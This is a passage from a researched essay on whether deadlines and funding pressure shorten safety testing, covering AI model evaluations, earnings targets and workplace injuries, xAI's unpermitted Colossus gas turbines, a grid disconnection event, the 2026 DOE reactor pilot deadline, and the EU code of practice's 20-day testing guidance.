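Better evidence would be a contract that made funding depend on a release date, a test plan from before the deal, and a record of what testers then skipped. Investigators had some of this for HealthCare.gov, where staff said they had run out of time for tests their contracts required. Nothing comparable seems to be public for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The claim that investor milestones have shortened AI safety tests is therefore a guess so far, though a link could exist without outsiders knowing, because funding contracts and test schedules are usually confidential.

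Investors don't always push for speed. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone within days of releasing it, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it. The order followed conversations between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan also summarised. Amazon's researchers had found ways around some of the model's safeguards, a problem Anthropic considered narrow. Amazon is one of Anthropic's major investors but also competes with it in AI, so its motives may have been mixed.

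### Earnings targets and injured workers

Evidence from other industries is much stronger, because listed companies are expected to meet analysts' earnings forecasts every quarter. Missing a forecast even slightly can cause a large fall in a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% after it missed a forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether this pressure leads to more injuries. They combined the accounts of 868 American companies with injury records from 2002 to 2011, for more than 35,000 yearly records of individual factories, warehouses and other sites. They left out financial companies, where few people get hurt, and regulated industries.

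Nobody records how much pressure managers feel, so the researchers inferred it from earnings results. They assumed that a company that met its forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, was especially likely to have strained to do so. They compared these companies with those that missed their forecasts or beat them by more.

Sites of companies that had only just met earnings expectations had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies' sites, an unadjusted difference of 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) puts the increase at roughly 12%.

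They also found signs of how this happens. At the companies that had only just succeeded, injuries rose with output per employee, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Injuries also rose where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. This second finding is less direct because companies don't publish their safety budgets.

The method may miss a real effect, because some companies land within two cents of a forecast by luck and some that narrowly missed had probably strained just as hard. It may also suggest an effect that isn't there, since a company with an unusually busy year might have more injuries for reasons unrelated to its forecast. The injury records are yearly, so they can't show whether accidents bunched before a reporting date.

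The most useful result for AI is that the link between financial pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and among companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Financial pressure seems to do less damage when companies face consequences for the harm.

Related studies mostly have similar findings. The UCLA Anderson Review describes one that found American companies close to their forecasts released 15% more toxic pollution, and another that found more injuries at companies short of cash or deeper in debt. The second may apply better to AI developers, which need outside money to keep going.

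By contrast, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where unions were weak. Managers at these companies also discussed safety more often on calls with investors. The two results can both be right, since analysts may deter carelessness in general while their forecasts encourage it when a company is close to a target. Another study found that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, but their new owners also wanted a clean safety record when they sold. An AI company preparing to list may have the same incentive.

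The 12% figure can't be applied to AI, because a warehouse injury is very different from a shortened model evaluation. But the study makes it plausible that a listed AI company would cut corners at the end of a quarter, particularly on work whose benefits don't appear in the accounts.

### What a listing makes more expensive

A counterargument is that a bad release costs a company more once it has gone public. Under American law, a company that sells shares to the public must describe the important risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if the prospectus is seriously misleading. After listing, the company must publish regular reports, and shareholders can sue over false statements in those too. An executive who assured investors that a model was thoroughly tested, after staff had warned that it wasn't, would be taking a considerable legal risk.

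But these laws mainly require honesty about risk and leave the company free to take it. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed losses of more than $80 billion this year in its filing and warned of investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Buyers still paid more than the expected price. A developer could presumably also disclose that its safety tests are short and imperfect, and proceed anyway.

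Investors may not punish a troubled release for long. Dina put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in early June, shortly before the company had to switch off Fable 5. By November the valuation was more than 50% higher. Many other things affected it, but the shutdown didn't ruin the listing.

A late launch can hurt the next quarter's sales. Shareholders could object if they knew how many days of testing the company had cut to avoid a delay, but developers often don't publish that number.

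## Data centres built at speed: xAI's Colossus and the grid

Much of the money that AI developers raise pays for data centres, which earn nothing until they are running. A builder in a hurry can shorten its own tests or switch on equipment before a regulator has reviewed it. The dispute over Colossus, a group of data centres that xAI has built around Memphis, Tennessee, is about equipment switched on before review. Court papers document the dispute unusually well.

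### 122 days in Memphis

A subsidiary of xAI began leasing a former appliance factory in Memphis in March 2024. In September, Elon Musk announced that 100,000 Nvidia chips were running there and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months, so it took over the project and "removed whatever was unnecessary". The account does not list what xAI removed. xAI then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

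Nobody outside the company seems to have set a date for Colossus. Every day saved was worth something, but no particular day was decisive.

The computers needed more electricity than xAI could quickly get from the grid, so it brought in gas turbines. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation, alleges that 16 turbines were powering the site by August 2024 and that xAI had not applied for an air permit for any of them. It also alleges that the site had 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, by the end of March 2025.

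An air permit is a release gate required by law. Before a large source of pollution starts up, a regulator decides which controls it needs and the public can comment. If the turbines are already running, neighbours breathe the exhaust during the review.

In 2025 the NAACP's lawyers threatened to sue over the Memphis turbines. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*, xAI then removed the unpermitted machines and obtained permits for the remaining 15. The county's permit limits them to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can make asthma worse. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed an appeal by the NAACP and a local group as moot.

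### A four-day answer from Mississippi

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company told the state's environmental regulator about its plans on 25 July 2025. Four days later, the regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months.

The first three turbines arrived on 1 August. There were 18 by October, 27 by January 2026, 46 in May and 69 in July. xAI did not notify the state before adding them, and the regulator said xAI didn't have to, as Rozier reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). By July their capacity was about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

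xAI planned to replace them with 41 permanent turbines, and the state approved a permit for those in March 2026. The NAACP's complaint quotes emails between state and federal officials about a "rush to get this permit finalized". The company, which SpaceX bought early in 2026, describes the process differently. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, a page it publishes under a newer name, puts the review at more than seven months. Both descriptions could be accurate, since officials can hurry the last weeks of a long review. The NAACP and two other groups have appealed against the permit, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

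The permanent turbines then ran late, which xAI blamed on its suppliers, but the data centre kept its power. On 30 July the state agreed that 13 of the temporary turbines could stay beyond the 12-month limit that had justified running them without permits, three of them by as much as five months. All 69 temporary turbines must stop by July 2027.

### What the federal agency and the court decided

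In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a new rule on gas turbines. EPA (2026) wrote that it had always regulated portable turbines as stationary sources, and that putting one on a vehicle did not change this. The agency considered treating temporary turbines as mobile engines, which would have freed them from permits. But it had no emission standards for mobile turbines, so an immediate exemption could have left them with "no emission standards at all".

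The rule did make temporary turbines easier to use. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a fact sheet, describes a new category for turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. Instead of testing them every year, owners need only a manufacturer's certificate and one performance test in the previous five years. The EPA pointed out that getting a permit can take longer than the temporary need for power lasts. Operators can't restart the 24 months by swapping one temporary turbine for another.

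Environmental groups took the rule as confirmation that xAI needed permits, while companies saw a possible way to avoid them in future. The law firm Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that an exemption for mobile turbines would take effect only if the EPA adopted a further rule. The agency has since proposed a change that could make it harder for the public to learn about and comment on planned data centres, according to the Associated Press's *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026).

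The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Pentagon had described the data centre as critical to national security (DiGangi, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026). The court rejected the government's attempt to end the case on 19 October. The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

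On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state had told xAI it was exempt, but held that the state's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue and does not settle what xAI owes.

xAI's best defence is that it asked the regulator and relied on the answer. That makes it harder to accuse the company of simply ignoring the law in Mississippi. But it had already been through a permit dispute in Memphis, so it knew that the exemption might not hold.

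### How much pollution

The NAACP's complaint compares the 27 turbines of early 2026 with the permanent plant.

| | Temporary turbines | Permanent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turbines | 27 | 41 |
| Capacity | 495 megawatts | 1,200 megawatts |
| Nitrogen oxides per year | About 1,700 tons (NAACP's estimate of the maximum) | 423 tons (permit limit) |
| Tons per megawatt | 3.4 | 0.35 |

The temporary turbines could emit almost ten times as much pollution per megawatt as the permit allows the permanent ones. One reason is that 13 of the 27, including all the larger machines, lacked selective catalytic reduction, equipment that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. According to an estimate in the complaint, controls that meet the standard required for a permit could cut emissions from those machines by about 90%. xAI now says it is investing in advanced controls, including selective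 catalytic reduction, for all its mobile turbines.

The 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, not a measurement. Actual emissions were probably lower, at least at first. A thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running on one day in October 2025. The estimates have grown with the plant. In May, the NAACP's lawyers estimated that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). The latest allegation is more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

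The company responds that monitoring shows local air "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", but does not say which pollutants or monitors it means. The NAACP says several years of monitoring show ozone, the main ingredient of smog, above the federal limit in Memphis and in the Mississippi county where the turbines stand. The two sides may be describing different measurements, or the company may be relying on the county's official status, which is still listed as meeting the standards.

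Neither claim isolates the effect of the turbines. Ozone was too high before they arrived, so they can't be the only cause. Ozone forms gradually as exhaust drifts and reacts in sunlight, so clean readings beside the plant wouldn't rule out harm further away. To find out how much the turbines added, researchers would need measurements from before and after the turbines started, adjusted for weather and traffic.

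### What waiting would have cost

Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. On that basis, leaving 495 megawatts unused for the about seven months the state took to review the permanent plant would mean $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion in lost revenue.

The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $26 million over the same seven months. Even if the court counted 27 violations a day, one for each turbine, the total would be about $715 million. The revenue estimate is rough and may be too high for a site that mainly trains models, but it would have to be several times too high before fines alone made waiting cheaper. The NAACP has asked for a court order to switch off the turbines, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

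### Testing with the power off

Pollution permits cover only what leaves the site. Whether the building itself works is a matter for commissioning, which ends with the full-system test.

In that last test, engineers usually connect load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the future computers. Then they cut grid power. Batteries have to take over instantly, backup generators have to start and accept the load, and the cooling has to recover before the rooms overheat, which can happen very quickly because AI computers are packed so densely. The engineers repeat the test with a generator or pump deliberately disabled, and finally check that the building can return to grid power.

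A single failure can delay testing by days, because the engineers have to find the cause, fix it and run the test again. If the contract sets damages for late handover, the builder pays for those days. The customer may already have chips waiting in a warehouse and rent about to start. These pressures make it tempting to skip some of the repeat tests, or to test one hall and assume the identical hall next door will behave the same way. TSB made a similar assumption when it tested only one of its two data centres.

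Colossus went from its first rack of computers to its first training run in 19 days, according to an Nvidia figure cited in Lockwood's online guide to supercomputers. Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres from satellite images and permits, assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. The two periods start at different points, and xAI could have tested the power and cooling with load banks before any computers arrived, so the 19-day figure isn't evidence that it skipped a test. There seems to be no public record of how xAI commissioned the building.

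Lighter testing might be reasonable for a site that only trains models. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they usually lose hours of work in a power cut, whereas a power cut at a bank's data centre could leave customers without access to their money. This argument applies only to reliability testing, because faulty wiring is just as dangerous to electricians at either site.

### The day 1,500 megawatts disappeared

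A data centre can pass its power-failure test and still cause problems for other users of the grid. On 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand then dropped off the grid almost at once.

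The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, found that the data centres' own equipment, not the grid company, had switched them to backup power. Some of this equipment counted voltage dips, and after three within a minute it moved the building to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand.

Power stations were suddenly producing more than people were using, so frequency and voltage rose. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that normally supports it. The rise was small and the grid stayed stable, but grid planners had mostly prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, which lowers frequency. A bigger loss of demand could raise voltage enough to trip other equipment.

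Rushed construction did not cause this event. The protective equipment worked as its owners intended, shielding the computers from bad power. A longer acceptance test of the usual kind would not have helped, because it checks whether the building can keep running when it loses grid power, and nobody was testing whether the grid could handle dozens of buildings disconnecting at once.

Construction speed matters because grid companies need accurate models of how a new data centre will react to a fault, and time to study them before it connects. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending better studies and commissioning checks for large users of power, and it issued another on the subject in 2026. Its binding standards were written for companies that run power stations and lines, so it has little direct authority over data centre owners. A 2025 Texas law requires the largest new users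 to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. This helps when electricity is scarce, but it doesn't stop computers from disconnecting from the grid automatically.

A site that makes all its own electricity can't cause this problem. Grid operators may therefore find on-site turbines attractive, even though they brought xAI into conflict with its neighbours.

### Injuries nobody can count

Construction is dangerous work, and haste is likely to make it more dangerous. When work is rushed, crews work longer shifts, more trades share the same space, and electricians may have to work in one part of a building while another part is already live. Caskey and Ozel's study of earnings targets found more injuries at companies under financial pressure, though it did not look at construction schedules.

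There seems to be no published injury or death rate for large AI sites in 2025 or 2026. Official American statistics group construction workers by trade and type of contractor, so an electrician's accident at a data centre goes into the same total as one at a shopping centre. Inspectors' reports on individual accidents can show that an employer broke a rule, but to calculate a rate, researchers would also need the hours worked at each site, which builders rarely publish.

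Even good records from one site would not be enough to show whether rushing makes construction more dangerous. American construction has roughly 10 deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, so a site with 5,000 of them would average one death every two years. If rushing doubled the risk, the site would still have a 37% chance of a year without a death, compared with 61% at the normal risk. To tell the difference, researchers would have to combine records from many sites and compare fast projects with slower ones of the same kind. Until somebody does that, the data can't show whether building AI data centres quickly has killed or injured more people.

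### Can fast building be safe?

Builders have a serious argument that they can work faster without cutting testing. Companies that put up the same building repeatedly know which tasks cause trouble and can order parts early. They can also assemble power and cooling units in a factory, where people work indoors at ground level and testers can find faults before delivery. Fewer workers then have to crowd onto the site. The time saved may leave more time for testing.

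xAI's record fits part of this argument, since it added its second 100,000 chips faster than its first. Some of its speed also came from starting with an existing building. But build times alone can't show that safety held up. For that, builders would need to publish their accident rates and the results of their final tests alongside their completion dates.

Reusing a design also repeats its mistakes. According to the NAACP's complaint, an xAI executive said at a public meeting about Colossus 1 that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there. The next site also opened with turbines that had no permits. The Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid together partly because so many of them had protective equipment that reacted in the same way. The first copy of a design usually has the most impatient customer, but a builder that will use the design twenty times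 has good reason to test that copy unusually thoroughly.

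## Reactors due by 4 July 2026

xAI set its own pace in Memphis. The developers of a group of small nuclear reactors, several of them designed with data centres in mind, had to work to a date from the White House. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which appears in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). Its goal was for at least three new test reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself.

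The 4 July deadline had no engineering basis. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which mostly defends the programme, accepts that Independence Day was chosen "for effect" and not to meet any specific need.

The reactors matter to AI because data centres often need electricity sooner than the grid can supply it. Amazon, Google and Meta are among the backers of small reactors, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). Aalo Atomics, one of the developers, plans to sell 50-megawatt plants made up of 10-megawatt reactors for AI data centres. Another, Deployable Energy, says it has more than $10 billion in letters of intent from possible customers, including data centres, though such letters rarely oblige anyone to buy. No data centre was relying on these test reactors for power in July 2026, so a few months' delay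 would have affected AI companies very little.

### Thirteen months for a new reactor

The Energy Department took applications for its Reactor Pilot Program until 21 July 2025. In August it chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which left the companies less than 11 months to meet the 4 July 2026 deadline. World Nuclear News' *US agencies take action to streamline nuclear roll-out* reported that companies had to pay all their own costs and show a "reasonable chance" of operating by July 2026.

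Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told NPR that research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction. The executive order itself allowed a similar time for other test reactors. It required the department to ensure that those on its own sites could be running safely within two years of a complete application.

Before construction began, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute warned in *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* that companies would have to build while the Department of Energy was still reviewing their designs. It feared "extraordinary pressure" on the department's licensing office to approve designs that needed more work, though it didn't object to the overlap itself.

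### Rules the department could rewrite itself

Commercial reactors normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that works largely in public. The Energy Department regulates its own reactors, which used to mean a handful on government land. The executive order extended this to private companies' test reactors, reasoning that a reactor that sells no electricity is for research. That distinction is rather weak, because the department also told applicants that its approval would help them raise money and get a commercial licence faster.

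The change of regulator made the rules easier to revise, because many of the department's requirements are in internal orders, which it can rewrite without asking for public comments. It rewrote orders in the autumn and winter of 2025 and gave the new versions to the companies but did not publish them. NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new versions and compared them with the old ones.

| Subject | Old orders | New orders |
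|---|---|---|
| Total length | Roughly 1,100 pages | About a third of that, a cut of over 750 pages |
| Site security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radiation doses | Within the legal limit and as low as reasonably achievable | Within the legal limit |
| Critical safety systems | An engineer responsible for each one | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
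| Protecting water supplies | Best available technology | No such requirement |

The content of the rules matters more for safety than their page count, since a short rule can still be strict. The new security order leaves out requirements for firearms training and emergency drills, and it no longer limits guards' working hours. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, said companies could now "write their own ticket" on security. He was especially worried because several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which is more attractive to thieves. The department replied that it had removed nothing significant to security.

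The engineer's job was to understand everything about one system whose failure could lead to a severe accident. The department called the requirement an "unnecessary burden" and said it had other ways to ensure safety. That may be true, but a person in that job is well placed to notice when a repaired part needs another test, which nobody noticed about Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors.

The dose rule, known as ALARA, is the most debatable of the cuts. American law limits a nuclear worker's dose to 50 millisieverts a year. If a thicker wall would reduce a worker's annual dose from 20 to 5 millisieverts at a modest cost, ALARA requires the operator to build it, even though 20 is already under the limit. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told NPR that dropping the rule could make reactors cheaper by allowing less concrete shielding and longer shifts.

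Huff thought ALARA was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it well beyond what was reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that ALARA had cost the industry money but did not think it had been a serious problem. Huff was much less sympathetic to the weaker environmental rules, which she thought the public should have had a chance to discuss.

The department's account of the change seems to conflict with its own documents. It told NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed", but Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had approved the end of ALARA in a memo that same month. The new orders suggest that staff had started removing it the previous August. The department also described the copies of the orders it gave companies as part of an "iterative effort", but the ones NPR saw had "Approved" on the cover. It made the orders public about a month after NPR's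 story, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

Shorter rules may not save much time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump dismissed in 2025, pointed out that detailed rules tell companies how to comply. Campbell worried that a company following the looser rule on sewers could break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

### The Concierge Team

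Each company also got a "Concierge Team" to help speed its application through the department. The team's members report directly to the energy secretary. NPR raised the possibility that senior officials could use this arrangement to press safety reviewers to hurry. The department said the team existed only to "add efficiency" and had no authority over the reviewers.

That answer is reasonable as far as formal powers go, but the Federal Register text directs the secretary to include representatives of any office with the authority to "oppose, or approve the application". The secretary was also responsible for meeting the president's goal, and in February 2026 he publicly promised that "multiple" reactors would be critical before 4 July. By contrast, investigators of the Columbia accident had told NASA to give some safety decisions to people with no responsibility for the schedule.

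There seems to be no public evidence that the team overruled a reviewer. One account suggests that the department made companies finish some of their safety work. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRIC industry day highlights lessons learned from pilot programs*, Christian Natoni, a department official in Idaho, listed worker safety and radiation protection programmes among the tasks that companies had underestimated and that had caused delays. He also stressed that experts must check anything companies produce with AI.

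The reviewers were stretched. About 30 experts from the department and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or about four people per design if they divided the work evenly.

### How much the date explains

Officials openly connected the new rules to the programme. At a meeting with nuclear executives in June 2025, Natoni promised "a streamlined set of requirements to support this reactor authorization activity". That is better evidence of a deadline's influence than exists for most of the AI releases.

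The department might have loosened its rules even without the date. The order separately told it to speed up its reviews of all advanced reactors, and loosening regulation was already the administration's policy. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed removing ALARA from its own rules while keeping the dose limits (Nuclear News, 2026), even though it had no reactors to start by 4 July. The date probably explains how quickly the department rewrote its rules better than it explains why the department loosened them. It may also explain why the department didn't consult the public, which would have taken months.

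### Four start-ups at almost no power

Four reactors went critical by the deadline, one more than the goal.

| Reactor | Date in 2026 | Place | Power when it went critical | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Almost none | Later reactors are meant to produce electricity |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | Emery County, Utah | Almost none | Ran at tens of kilowatts of heat, then powered a desktop computer |
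| Deployable Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Almost none | Tests planned up to full power |
| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Almost none | A separate 10-megawatt reactor planned for 2027 |

All four passed the same kind of test, called zero-power criticality. In this test, the chain reaction sustains itself, but the reactor doesn't reach full operating temperature or need a coolant to carry heat away, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*. Aalo's reactor passed at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July.

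Ward 250 has done the most since. *Race against the clock for US Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Molinelli, 2026) reports that it was producing 10 kilowatts of heat by 22 June, with a first target of 100 and a maximum of 250. At a later live event, Valar ran the reactor at 37% of full power to switch on an Nvidia desktop computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage*. Valar is working with Nvidia on a 30-megawatt AI data centre.

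The magazine Nuclear Engineering International cited an estimate that Valar's commercial design, at up to 5 megawatts of electricity, is about 50 times as powerful as the test reactor was in that demonstration. The real gap is probably much larger. If full power means 250 kilowatts, 37% is about 93 kilowatts, but that is heat. The test reactor uses a thermoelectric generator, which typically converts less than a tenth of the heat into electricity, so it may have delivered only a few kilowatts of electricity. Valar plans to use a gas turbine in its commercial reactors.

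Investors backed Valar anyway, and it had raised $1 billion by August, according to Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026).

### How narrow the goal was

The order required reactors to reach criticality, which is much easier than reaching full power or generating electricity. That was the requirement from the start, so nobody lowered it when time ran short, though the department did relax two other parts of the order.

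The order called for three reactors in a pilot programme "outside the National Laboratories". When Unity went critical, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had fulfilled the president's directive. But Unity belonged to a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, and Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) noted that the order's literal terms "may not yet have been met". Aalo's reactor, which was in the pilot programme, went critical three days later, resolving that objection.

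The location was a bigger departure, because only Ward 250 was outside a national laboratory. The Department of Energy's own page on the programme describes the aim as three reactor designs "located outside" the laboratories, although the order could be read as meaning reactors built and run by private companies rather than by laboratories.

| How strictly one reads the goal | Reactors that met it by 4 July |
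|---|---|
| Critical, with the department's approval | 4 |
| Also in the Reactor Pilot Program | 3 |
| Also outside a national laboratory | 1 |

Relaxing the location requirement was probably good for safety. The Idaho laboratory is remote and has staff who have handled nuclear fuel for decades, whereas Ward 250 was running in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert.

Companies had good reason to choose the smallest test that would count. Aalo broke ground on its planned power reactor, Aalo-X, soon after its selection in August 2025. The reactor that went critical was a separate one, which Aalo apparently started at least about two months later, since the company says it took less than eight months to go from groundbreaking to chain reaction. The Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless called this second reactor Aalo-X in its announcement.

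Radiant, by contrast, entered a reactor meant to run at full power. In the spring it was optimistic about meeting the deadline, according to Exchange Monitor's *Advanced nuclear companies confident of meeting July 4 deadline*. By late June its chief nuclear officer, Rita Baranwal, expected the reactor to be in its test building by the 4th but probably not critical, she told NPR for *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). A company with a more ambitious test could therefore look less successful than one that had only started a chain reaction.

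Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the clean-energy group ClearPath, concluded that the goal "turned out to be conservative". That is true of the total, but eight of the 11 projects in the pilot programme missed the date, even though the department had selected them all for their chance of meeting it.

The president sensibly asked for only three successes. If each of 11 projects has a one-in-three chance of finishing on time, and their chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least three will. The department could therefore let any one company run late and still meet the goal, which CMS could not do with HealthCare.gov. There was less room for delay by late June, when only two reactors had gone critical and every remaining candidate mattered.

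### What a zero-power test shows about safety

Mark-0 first went critical in a zero-power test. Such a test checks whether the fuel and controls behave as the designers calculated, and it gives staff practice in loading fuel. It can't show whether the reactor will stay cool when it is producing power. The test therefore confirmed much less than the Department of Energy (2026) claimed when it announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely".

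Cooling is central to reactor safety because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat after a reactor shuts down. After a long run, this heat starts at about 6% of full power and is still around 1% a few hours later. A 10-megawatt reactor of the kind Aalo wants to sell would produce roughly 30 megawatts of heat when running, so it would have to get rid of about 1.8 megawatts just after shutdown. Ward 250 would have to get rid of 15 kilowatts after running at its maximum power, about as much as ten small electric heaters produce. After a zero-power test, there is almost no decay heat to remove.

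All four start-ups were fairly safe for the public because a core that has barely run contains little of the radioactive material that makes a large accident so harmful. Such a core can still kill the people beside it if the chain reaction runs out of control. In 1961 three operators died at SL-1, a small army reactor on what is now the Idaho laboratory's land, after one of them pulled a control rod too far out while the reactor was shut down.

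No serious accident seems to have been reported at any of the four new reactors, but that is weak evidence about whether the department removed too many rules. Even if each start-up had a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no serious accident at any of them. Some of the changes also couldn't have caused visible harm by July. Weak security goes unnoticed until someone tries to steal fuel, and slightly higher radiation doses might cause a few extra cancers decades later.

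Lyman called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said people should not confuse a working test reactor with one that can make electricity safely and steadily. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that supports expanding nuclear power, also thought three critical reactors "wouldn't really be a milestone". Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, was glad that developers were finally building small reactors after 40 years of talking about them.

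Touran's side has a good safety argument too. Breakthrough Journal points out that nuclear developers have often gone straight from designs and tests of single parts to a full-scale commercial plant, then discovered the faults while building for a customer, when corrections cost most. A cheap prototype reveals some of those faults earlier. The essay also describes the date as a "forcing function" for some developers, so on this view the deadline produced more testing than there would have been without it. TSB used almost the same phrase for its first migration date, but its customers depended on the result. Nobody needed electricity from these reactors, so their developers can spend as long as they like on the next tests.

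Whether the deadline made reactors safer depends on the tests at higher power and on what the NRC does with the results. Companies will still need the NRC's approval to sell electricity, and another of Trump's May 2025 orders requires it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC could use the measurements from the test reactors and still examine each design itself. If it relies on the Energy Department's earlier approval to save time, any mistake the department made while rushing to meet the 4 July deadline could end up in reactors that run for decades.

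## Commitments that protect testing time

The Energy Department could rewrite the safety rules that might have delayed its reactors past the 4 July deadline. Most promises about testing AI models have the same weakness, because the company that makes a promise can usually change, reinterpret or ignore it with few consequences. Much therefore depends on the promise's exact wording and on who can waive it.

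### Twenty business days

The most specific official figure for testing time is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. It adds that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and most evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

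The 20 days are only an example of an appropriate testing period, so a developer can argue that a familiar automated test needs less time. The figure applies to the developer's own testers as well as outside testers.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate time too, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside tests if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, judged partly by whether it scores no higher on capability tests. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because it counts missing evidence against a launch, rather than in favour of it as happened the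 night before Challenger's launch.

The code covers only companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test models itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission's testers access to model weights and to everything a developer's own employees can see (2026).

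There is little sign so far that the 20-day minimum has changed practice. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came fairly close, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. This suggests that developers don't treat 20 days as the normal minimum for every outside tester, though it doesn't prove a breach, since other testers may have had longer and the code allows exceptions.

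The industry prefers flexible testing schedules. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which the leading developers fund, suggests bringing in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A fixed number of days would be too long for a small update and too short for a new kind of danger, but under this wording the developer decides what counts as meaningful, usually with a launch date already in mind.

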